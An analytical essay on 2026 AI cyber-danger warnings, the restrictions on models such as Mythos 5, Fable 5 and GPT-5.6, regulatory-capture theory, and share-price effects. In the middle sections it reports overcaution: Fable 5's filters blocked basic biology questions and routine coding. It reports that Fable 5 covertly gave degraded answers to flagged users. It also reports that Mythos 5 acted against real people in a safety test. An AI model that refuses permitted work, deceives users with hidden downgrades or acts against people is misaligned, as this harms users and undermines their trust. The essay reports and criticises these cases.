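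That share is steady, but the total is much larger, so more flaws are being exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If VulnCheck counted the 1,363 the same way, the rate since July has been almost 200 a month, which would be an alarming jump right after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 became widely available. But a difference in counting is at least as likely. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 new entries in the first eight months of the year, so there was no such jump in July or August.

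Other counts show a smaller increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Cisco's researchers as saying that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and one covered a flaw that attackers were known to have exploited. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's count of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025.

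Even the 1.4% is hard to interpret, because the exploited share can fall when more flaws are published, without anyone becoming safer. Zero Day Clock avoids dividing exploited flaws by published ones because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the published count. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some of these organisations have been clearing backlogs.

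VulnCheck also argues that the talk of danger "isn't adding up", because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. But defenders found and reported all 442, so the count would not include a flaw that a criminal found with Fable 5 and kept secret. The figure shows that publishing AI-found flaws has not led to many attacks on them so far, but it is weak evidence about attackers who use AI themselves.

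Attackers were using AI before Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on sale. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed the attacker had developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it on a large scale, and thought it might have stopped the attack in time. Because neither model was on sale yet, the case belongs to the baseline.

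Counts of exploited flaws don't record the attackers' tools, so they can't show whether anyone has since used Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 in an attack. Only the developer's logs, or files recovered from an attacker, could establish that. Under its June commitments, Anthropic shows its misuse reports to the government before publishing them, so the public may learn of such cases late. Mythos 5 did act against real people in the British AI Security Institute's July test, but no attacker had told it to.

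### What the restrictions cost

Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks in June because of an order meant to improve security, and Fable 5's users lost it for 18 days. Defenders outside the programme went without the strongest models for longer. Anthropic let vetted security professionals use its ordinary models with fewer filters. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company combined that scheme with Glasswing into three levels of access.

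Ordinary users mostly noticed the filters. After Fable 5 returned in July, some complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine programming requests would go to the weaker Opus 4.8 and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work. Nobody has published the rate of wrongly blocked requests, and complaints on social media come mostly from people who were blocked, so it is impossible to tell how many users the filters affected or how seriously.

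At launch, Fable 5 also secretly gave weaker answers to users whom a filter had flagged for suspected distillation. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the downgrade visible on 11 June, the Stimson Center reports. A hidden downgrade is worse than a refusal for an honest user, who may rely on the poor answer or blame the model for it.

The Stimson Center is more concerned about patching, and argues that restricting access diverts money and attention from it. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027, but accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to patching, but the backlog supports the argument that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty.

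### Reading an absence of harm

Suppose that nobody has used these models for a major attack. The danger may have been exaggerated, or the restrictions and filters may have worked. How much a quiet period should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was in each case:

new odds of real danger = old odds × P(quiet | real danger) / P(quiet | false alarm)

In an example with invented percentages, a reader starts out 50% sure that the danger was real. If it was real but the restrictions worked well, the chance of seven quiet months might be 80%. If it was a false alarm, the chance might be 95%, since a major attack could happen for other reasons. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 0.84, which lowers the reader's 50% only to 46%. If everybody had had the same model without safeguards, real danger might have left only a 30% chance of a quiet period, and the reader would go from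 50% to 24%. Months without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of a false alarm while the restrictions are in place.

Reports may also understate attacks during a quiet period, because spies try to stay hidden and victims may never learn what tools an intruder used. Garrity warned in July that it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up with discovery, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication.

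Harm from an equally capable model without safeguards would be much better evidence. Anthropic predicted in May that if somebody released one, it would "soon become dramatically cheaper and easier" for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Chinese open-weight models had not reached that level by July. The Stimson Center expected an open equivalent of Mythos by June 2027, based on an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months.

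Once such a model is released, the total number of exploited flaws will be a poor measure of its effects, because defenders' discoveries can also raise that number when a patch or published demonstration shows attackers where to look. Zero-day attacks are a better measure, since the attackers must have found those flaws themselves or bought them from someone who did. In Google's figures, zero-day attacks rose from eight a month to 11. If Google's total includes zero-days, about three-fifths of the increase in exploitation came from flaws that were already known. That fits faster use of published flaws better than a surge in secret discoveries.

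About a third of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in website-management software, many of them in WordPress plugins. Attackers with so many easy targets may have little use for a model that can break into a browser. If the April warning was right, unskilled groups with an open model should start attacking browsers and operating systems, which used to require expertise.

Anthropic's ledger allows a more direct test, because researchers will later be able to use its fingerprints to check which unpublished flaws the company knew about. If attackers exploit many of these flaws before maintainers fix them, the danger was real and the backlog did harm. If they exploit hardly any, even after an equally capable open model has been available for a year or two, the warning was probably exaggerated, at least for open-source software. Repairs could explain that result only if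 maintainers patched far more than the eighth of the flaws they had fixed by November.

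## How a danger claim could serve an industry

The tests and later events don't rule out that somebody exaggerated the danger for profit. Long before 2026, economists had worked out how a warning or a safety rule can make money for an industry, mostly by studying oil, airlines and trucking. Their theories make the suspicion possible to check because they identify who would have to gain and how.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

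George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Firms can ask the state for cash, but cash attracts new firms that want a share. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter its market. For example, by 1971 the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

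One of Stigler's examples was the United States' limits on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. The official reason for them was to ensure enough domestic oil in a war. Stigler asked whether a cheaper measure would have served that purpose. A tariff would have, and the treasury would have kept the profits that the limits gave to the oil industry. He concluded that defence was not the real reason.

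Lutnick's June order was also poorly suited to its stated purpose. But the mismatch in the oil limits made an industry richer, while the June order reduced Anthropic's sales. Such a mismatch suggests an industry's influence only if the industry profits from it. Haste explains the June order at least as well as industry influence does.

Stigler accepted that some regulation hurts the regulated industry, but thought such cases were exceptional. He also found that politics often favours small firms. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. So political influence over AI rules would not necessarily help the biggest developers.

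*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory, in which a safety rule can do good and still favour large firms. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established drug makers can afford it more easily than small ones. This version suits AI better than Stigler's because it can apply even if the danger is real.

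### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some American laws used to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle used this example to explain why costly regulations survive. The moral group gives politicians a reason they can state in public, and the commercial group has money and organisation. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other.

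In the AI version, the Baptists are researchers and officials who fear cyberattacks, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit from limits on their competitors. Such a company can also employ researchers who fear cyberattacks. The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong.

Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Almost every rule has some moral supporters and some commercial winners, so finding both proves little. Details on which the two groups would disagree are more useful. Baptists, for example, would want the police to arrest bootleggers as well as close the bars. Similarly, someone who sincerely feared a dangerous model would want limits on how its developer uses it internally, while a company that only wanted to hold back competitors would resist them.

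*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later paper by another economist, says that a moral argument's success also depends on who is in power. The Trump administration generally opposed AI regulation, so a company that wanted a rule in 2026 would have done better to cite national security than fairness or privacy.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a company that wants to weaken its competitors can often do better by making their products more expensive to produce than by selling below cost and hoping to recover the losses later. This can be profitable immediately, even if the competitors stay in business, because they sell less or charge more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

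Usually a rule costs the dominant firm something too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked out when it would still gain. If its output stays the same,

change in profit = output × rise in price − rise in its own costs

The firm therefore gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit.

Suppose every AI developer has to pay $20 million a year for a safety audit (the numbers here are invented). That is $2 per customer for a company with ten million subscribers and $100 per customer for one with 200,000. The small company leaves the market, and the price of a yearly subscription rises by $5. The large company takes in an extra $50 million, which leaves it $30 million ahead after the audit, even if it gains none of the small company's customers. But if subscribers can easily switch to a free open-weight model, the price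 may rise by only $1, and the large company would lose $10 million.

The government's August framework exempts open-weight models, so it leaves the cheapest substitutes alone. That makes it a poor tool for raising prices.

Salop and colleagues also argued that the search for extra profit doesn't explain a rule that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in such profit. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, so this test rules out Anthropic using it to burden competitors. It doesn't rule out competitors using the order to burden Anthropic. Even a rule that could bring in such profit may be justified, because the same rule can help consumers and enrich some producers.

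The kind of rule a company asks for may reveal more than its general support for regulation does. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson applies this idea to Anthropic, which favours audits. He argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits, while legal liability for harm would grow with what a product does and cost Anthropic more.

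### Danger as advertising

A danger claim might also make money for a company without leading to any regulation. Buyers can't easily tell how good a new model is, but if its maker warns that it can break into every major operating system, they will reasonably infer that it is also very good at programming. News outlets repeat an alarming warning more readily than a sales pitch, and the company doesn't pay for the coverage. The company can then sell the model to selected customers, or to everybody with safeguards added. A warning from the government may be even better publicity, because the government isn't selling the model.

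A danger claim has limited commercial value. Customers can try competing models, and a bank may not want a product that its regulators have called a threat. The company also can't control what officials do with its warning, as Anthropic discovered in June. Frightening publicity works best when nobody can check it, but Anthropic published fingerprints of unpatched flaws and let contractors review its bug reports. That is some evidence that Mythos Preview was not only a publicity stunt, though publicity may still have played a part.

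### Who could profit, and how

A company could profit from a restriction on its model if customers take the restriction as evidence of how capable the model is. Customers who can't have the model would then want it more and buy it when it returns. Until then, approved customers may pay a high price for early access. The company profits only if these extra sales exceed the sales it loses during the restriction. It can plan for that when it chooses the restriction itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This explanation is much less plausible for an order that arrived without warning and had no end date.

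Rivals can profit more directly. When Fable 5 went offline, its users needed another model that day, and some may not have switched back. But rivals gain only if the restriction doesn't spread to them, and within two weeks OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6. Companies called officials around the time of the order, but nobody has published what they asked for. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, stood to lose money from the shutdown.

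Established companies as a group could profit if a danger claim leads to a rule that keeps competitors out. Open-weight developers would be especially vulnerable to a rule that required monitoring or recall. Salop and colleagues argue that a rule could also raise every firm's costs and still increase all their profits, because it makes the firms produce less, which they could not have agreed to do themselves. A compulsory slowdown might likewise raise AI companies' profits by sparing them an expensive race.

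Such a group has to agree on what to ask for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think firms can unite more easily behind deregulation, which lowers everybody's costs, than behind barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. But the AI companies may be few enough to unite behind barriers. When Amodei proposed in September that the leading developers slow down together under outside supervision, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day, according to Erickson.

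Investors can profit from a belief before anybody knows whether it is true. If a warning convinces people that a company has an exceptional model, its share price rises and an investor can sell at a profit, even if the restriction costs the company revenue. Someone who owns shares in several AI companies might also welcome a rule that hurts one of them and protects the rest. But a warning can also frighten investors, because it raises the prospect of lawsuits and further bans.

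Groups outside the AI industry could also benefit from a danger claim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies and many other professions, and that these groups might try to influence an AI regulator to protect themselves.

### Explanations that don't involve profit

The simplest alternative is that the people giving the warning believe it. A developer's testers see a model do something alarming, they tell their managers, and the company holds the model back. The company may be wrong and may still make money, but it would have given the same warning without the prospect of profit.

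Another explanation is official caution. Yandle noticed that regulators often choose rules that are expensive for everyone else, and he suggested that they do this to avoid mistakes, difficult enforcement and trouble with politicians. An official who allows a model that criminals then use to rob a bank will probably be blamed, but hardly anyone will blame an official for useful work that people could not do while the model was offline. Yandle added that simple rules that apply to everyone leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A ban on all foreign nationals is such a rule, and official caution explains the form of the June order better than any of the routes to profit does.

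Officials might also use a danger claim as political leverage. They could restrict a product on security grounds, which are hard to dispute in public, and then ask the company for a favour or more obedience in return for lifting the restriction.

These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted company profits | It welcomes the restriction, and its later sales more than make up for the lost ones | It fights the restriction and permanently loses customers |
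| Rivals profit | They encourage the restriction, try to keep it off their own models and gain lasting customers | They ask officials to treat all models alike |
| Established companies profit together | They lobby for rules with high fixed costs that also cover open-weight models, and fewer firms enter | They support exemptions for small firms and open models |
| Investors profit | Valuations rise on news of danger, and insiders sell or raise money soon afterwards | Valuations fall on the same news |
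| Sincere concern | Private warnings match public ones, and the company accepts limits that bring it no publicity | Internal messages treat the danger as a sales pitch |
| Official caution | Officials act quickly and bluntly, then relax when others share the responsibility | They tailor the restriction carefully or knowingly accept some risk |
| Political leverage | Equally capable models get different treatment, and officials ask for unrelated favours | Officials treat critics and allies alike |

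Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some of the predictions are weak tests. For example, rivals would gain customers from a shutdown whatever its cause. Companies' private requests to officials would be much better evidence, because sincere companies would probably have asked for different things than self-interested ones.

### When an interested party's warning is evidence

A warning from someone who would profit from it can still be informative. How informative it is depends partly on how much that person would have lost by giving a false warning.

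Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Cheap talk is informative when both want the same thing, as when a passenger warns a driver about an oncoming car. It is much less informative when the speaker gains from being believed whether or not the statement is true. A costly signal is an action that a bluffer would lose too much by taking. Expense alone isn't enough. If a company burned a million dollars, that would show that it was rich but not that its model was dangerous, because it would lose the same amount whether or not the model was dangerous.

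Anthropic gave up revenue when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, so its decision is better evidence of danger than a press release. That evidence would be weaker if the publicity was worth more than the lost sales, or if the company didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone anyway. The findings it let outsiders check are stronger evidence, because false ones would have embarrassed it. A company that warns about a competitor's model gives up no revenue, so its warning deserves more suspicion unless it comes with proof.

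Suppose 20 of 100 new models are actually dangerous (the numbers are invented). Before hearing any warning, a reader should think there is a 20% chance that a particular model is dangerous.

A hypothetical developer profits from warning that its models are dangerous. Of its 100 models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. It issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones, so about 18 of its warnings are correct and 48 are false. For a reader who knows these rates, a warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 27%.

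Another developer loses money whenever it gives a warning. It warns about a dangerous model with probability 0.5 and a harmless one with probability 0.1, so it warns about 10 of the dangerous models and 8 of the harmless ones. Of its 18 warnings, 10 are correct, so a warning raises the reader's belief that the model is dangerous to 56%. By the same rule used for the months without a major attack, the first developer's warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and the second's by five (0.5 divided by 0.1).

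The reluctant developer fails to warn about half of the dangerous models, but its warnings are stronger evidence of danger because it gives so few false ones. Its silence is weaker evidence of safety, since a model it doesn't warn about still has a 12% chance of being dangerous, compared with 6% for the eager developer. A profit motive matters because it makes false warnings more likely.

Under the same rule, an official who merely repeats the eager developer's warning adds no new evidence, so belief should stay at 27%. If the official had tested the model independently and was just as prone to false alarms as the developer, belief should rise to 36%. Jassy's warning and Sacks's public explanation in June both concerned Amazon's finding, so they are nearly one piece of evidence. The National Security Agency reportedly pushed for controls earlier and may have relied on separate evidence.

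### What would prove capture

Critics of AI regulation often use the phrase "regulatory capture", which Stigler never used in his article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss define it as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

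- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change

An industry's motive or gain doesn't prove that it shaped a regulation. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. They are similarly cautious about a famous 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer advised a railway president to use the new railway regulator instead of trying to abolish it. The letter shows only what one lawyer hoped would happen.

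New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that perhaps no case has met it without dispute. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board came closest, but they find proof of intent elusive even there. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think people currently make the opposite mistake, seeing capture where there is none, far more often.

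The June order falls well short of that standard. Nobody has shown what the public interest required, which depends on the marginal risk of Fable 5, and no published document shows a company asking for the order to profit from it. The August framework is a better candidate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft that the public never saw. But their comments are also secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies changed the draft.

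*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official who confirmed in October that the company had written a draft AI safety bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. The company clearly acted on purpose, but whether the bill would have harmed the public depends on its terms. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that "capture" is the wrong word when big companies create the rules themselves. Carpenter and Moss would still call this capture, because their definition covers industries that shape a law from the start.

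Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. In weak capture, special interests make a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or completely replaced it. So proof that AI companies had shaped a safety rule in their favour would not be enough reason to scrap it.

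An industry can also capture policy to weaken it, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The exemption for open-weight models and the removal of a longer review period from the June executive order are possible examples. Anyone who alleges capture in either case would have to meet the same standard of proof.

### Capture in AI policy so far

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most did not think the industry had captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that the industry would get weak rules or none at all.

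Experts in only three interviews raised the possibility that companies might use regulation against competitors. One said developers weren't trying to do this yet because their products weren't commercially successful. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost billions of dollars. The first reason is out of date, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. The second still partly holds, because a small company that can't afford to train a frontier model is shut out even without a safety audit requirement. It applies less to open-weight developers, who have already paid for their models.

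The experts named agenda-setting most often as the way companies exert influence. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. In 2024 they used national security to argue against rules, and in 2026 the government used it to restrict the companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also found that the arguments that most often accompanied capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. At least the first two are arguments for less regulation, so they fit corrosive capture better than a plot to exaggerate danger.

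Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation more in public than in private, so their public support is weak evidence of what they want. They also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit from weaker rules. Their seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they took place more than two years before the government restricted a model.

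A larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 public comments on US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters for the same length of text. They would be expected to have supplied more if they were using the comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. The study therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. Its method can't be applied to the August framework, because the government consulted companies about it in private.

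## Who gained and who lost money

If danger claims enrich AI companies and their investors, some of the gains should be visible in share prices, funding rounds and customers' choices. We can check this against five events: Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview, the order of 12 June, the limits on GPT-5.6, the government's August framework, and Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay training its next model. The table shows whether each group most plausibly gained or lost money. Many entries are inferences from who could sell what at the time, because the companies haven't published the sales figures needed to check them.

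| Event | Restricted firm | Rivals | Cloud companies | Open-weight developers | Chinese developers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview withheld (April) | Lost general sales, gained publicity | Little change | Gained early access as partners | Little change | Little change | Anthropic's gained, mainly as its sales rose |
| Order against Anthropic (12 June) | Lost sales and a reputation for reliability | Gained some customers, then faced similar limits | Mixed: stakes at risk, other models to sell | Gained | Gained | Small, brief loss |
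| GPT-5.6 limits (from 26 June) | Lost about two weeks of sales | Little gain until Fable 5 returned | Little change | Gained | Gained | More risk of delays |
| Federal framework (August) | Some delay, but a say in the rules | Closed developers without an invitation lost | Little change | Gained an exemption | Gained if their models are open | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training delay (30 November) | Lost at least six weeks | Gained time | Little change | Gained time | Gained time | Anthropic's gained that day |

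Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the columns for open-model developers and Chinese developers overlap. These are the only two groups that probably gained from all three government actions.

### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. A share rises and falls with the whole market, so they first estimate how it normally moves and then see how far it departed from that when the news arrived:

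expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β is how strongly the share's return moves with the market's, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. Both come from past prices, usually over several months. Suppose a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market rises 1% on the day of the news and the share rises 4%, the expected return was 1.5% and the abnormal return is 2.5%. That would be remarkable if the share's return rarely differed from its expected return by more than half a percentage point, but not if it often differed by three points.

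The method can work for AI news when the companies are publicly traded and there are many events, because unrelated news then partly averages out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses 29 releases of frontier models and finds that shares more exposed to AI did better around the release dates than shares less exposed. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at a few announcements connected with Anthropic early that year and finds that shares fell most at companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly, though it calls this result exploratory. Neither paper measures how investors react when somebody calls a model too dangerous to release.

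There is no share price to study for most of the five events. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that there was previously no public market for its ordinary shares. Trading began on 19 November, after four of the events. OpenAI was also private in June.

Some of Anthropic's shareholders were publicly traded, but they are so large that an effect on Anthropic would barely move their share prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes the two companies were expected to hold after the share sale. If the June order had cut Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by 10%, a 13.7% stake would have lost about $13 billion, or 0.3% of the roughly $4.3 trillion value of Google's parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's shares fell by 6%, twenty times as much, on 22 June alone,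 and Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed that day's fall in technology shares to worries about AI spending.

A government's claim that a model is too dangerous to release should raise the developer's value by suggesting that the model is unusually capable, but also lower it by suggesting that the developer may not be free to sell the model. The share price shows only the net effect, so even if that were measured perfectly, a large loss from the restriction could hide a large gain from publicity.

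### Anthropic's valuation in the spring

Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. It announced Mythos Preview about seven weeks before the May round, just when a company would want investors to hear that it had an extraordinary model. The Next Web (2026) reported that, two weeks after the announcement, a shareholder told Business Insider that a well-known fund had offered to buy existing Anthropic shares at a price that implied a valuation of $1.05 trillion.

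But Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists its annualized revenue as $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. Investors therefore valued the company at about $27 per dollar of annual revenue before the announcement and at most $20.50 after it. If fear of Mythos had made them value Anthropic beyond what its business justified, that ratio should have risen.

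Anthropic may still have benefited from the publicity. Investors often pay less per dollar of sales as a company grows, and news about Mythos may have helped Anthropic sell its other models. The fund's offer is weaker evidence than the funding round because no sale had been completed and the shareholder who described the offer had an interest in a high price.

Investors were also losing enthusiasm for OpenAI. Its existing shares traded at a valuation of about $880 billion, only 3% above its last funding round, and sellers had outnumbered buyers five to one in the first quarter. This shift began before Anthropic's announcement, which came a week after the quarter ended.

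### The June order and Anthropic's price

In June, the closest thing to an Anthropic share price was a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that tracks what traders expect the company's shares to be worth. Buyers of the contract don't own any shares. It fell 3.7% to about $1,627 on the day after the order, according to a CoinDesk story carried by LCX. *The Anthropic Case* (Tegin, 2026) reports that within days it had risen to about $1,711, roughly 1% above its price before the order. An Anthropic executive had just predicted that the models would return within days.

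Outstanding contracts were worth only $8.6 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's valuation, so a few traders could have moved the price. The price had also been above $1,800 after Fable 5's launch and had already fallen somewhat before the order arrived.

Still, one would expect only a small fall, because few sales were at stake. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and *Fable Banned!* (StreetSignal, 2026), a traders' newsletter, pointed out that the company's revenue to date had come from them. With revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic would have lost about $2.3 billion, or a quarter of one percent of its valuation, if it had closed entirely for 18 days. The order may even have saved Anthropic money. Axios' *AI+* (2026) explains that AI companies often run their most powerful models at a loss at first, and that subscribers were to have Fable 5 for two weeks before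 paying extra for it.

The possibility that the government would issue another such order mattered more. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought the order was bad news for American technology companies unless it proved temporary. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," he wrote. Business customers were already reluctant to sign long contracts in case a competitor brought out a better model, and the risk of losing access gave them another reason to be.

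FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated before and after the order what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after listing its shares (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026).

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate of value | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Pessimistic estimate (10% chance of less) | $750 billion | $627 billion |
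| Chance of listing before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |

The middle estimate rose because SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had just listed at a very high price, which made other large listings look more valuable. The order lowered the pessimistic estimate. When Commerce withdrew its controls, FutureSearch raised that estimate to about $720 billion, recovering three-quarters of the loss. These figures are one forecaster's judgment, but they fit what followed. On 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares were trading at prices that valued the company at $1.2 trillion, though few owners were willing to sell. Anthropic listed four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

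The order hurt Anthropic only briefly, and nothing suggests that the company ended up better off because of it. The rise to $1.2 trillion could reflect relief, the attention the dispute had attracted, or unrelated sales growth.

### Zhipu's 33% day

On Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order, shares in Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, rose as much as 48% in Hong Kong and closed up about 33%. The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) attributes this to banks betting that cheap Chinese models would win customers Anthropic could no longer serve. Z.ai encouraged the idea by writing on social media that advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (quoted in Gordon, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, 2026).

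This is the largest price move that anyone has linked to a danger claim, but other news could also have contributed to it. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, its best model so far, at the same time as the order. NDTV also reports that JPMorgan had raised its target for the share price from HK$950 to HK$1,400 and that Zhipu planned a second listing in Shanghai. JPMorgan may have raised its target partly because of the order, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The share price was also volatile already, having risen more than 800% since January.

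American technology shares also rose that Monday, the day after the United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding. *AI Stock News Briefing* (2026), a minor newsletter from Kilroy's Daily Briefings, linked the early rise in chip shares to the memorandum. The gains are therefore weak evidence that investors didn't care about the order.

Gordon reports that the four most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. But the figures were for the week before, when Fable 5 was available on most days, so they are weak evidence that the order drove customers to Chinese models. Price alone would lead many customers to choose DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The order probably sped up a shift to Chinese models that price had started.

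American rivals had less to gain than they might have hoped. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. But an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so the better a rival's next model was, the more likely it was to face the same trouble.

### "Hugely bearish"

When the government limited GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the news was "hugely bearish" for investors. He expected "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors would pay less for AI companies if the government could delay their most valuable products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

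These remarks are some evidence against the theory that investors wanted the restrictions. Pincus owns part of two AI companies, so he is close to the kind of investor who might welcome a rule that hurt one company and protected the rest, but he complained about the uncertainty. Two investors don't represent all of them, though, and an investor who hoped to profit from restrictions would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

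Kedrosky's prediction hasn't come true so far. Peterson notes that by October OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The companies might have been worth even more without the restrictions, but the GPT-5.6 preview lasted only 13 days, and an investor looking ten years ahead has little reason to mind. The New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was inclined to put off listing its shares until 2027, but the reasons were heavy spending, the reporting required of public companies, and SpaceX's falling share price, rather than the restrictions.

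There are no useful price moves for the August framework. An event study needs a moment when investors learn something, but most of them learned about the unpublished framework in pieces, from the press.

### The delay of 30 November

The last event appears to offer the strongest evidence for the theory that AI companies profit from fear. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making the model behave as intended. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed up 15.86% at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

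A rough event study is possible this time. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day, so the abnormal return on Anthropic's shares was 14.4% if they normally move in step with the index, or 13% if they move twice as strongly. Both figures are very large, so the choice between these assumptions hardly matters.

The size of the share's ordinary price swings matters more, and it had traded for only six days. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that it was down 6% before the market opened on its second day. The following week it dropped below the $83 at which Anthropic had sold its shares, and by that Friday it was back at about $92. Since the share can gain more than 10% in a few days without an announcement of this kind, an announcement might account for only a small part of a 16% gain.

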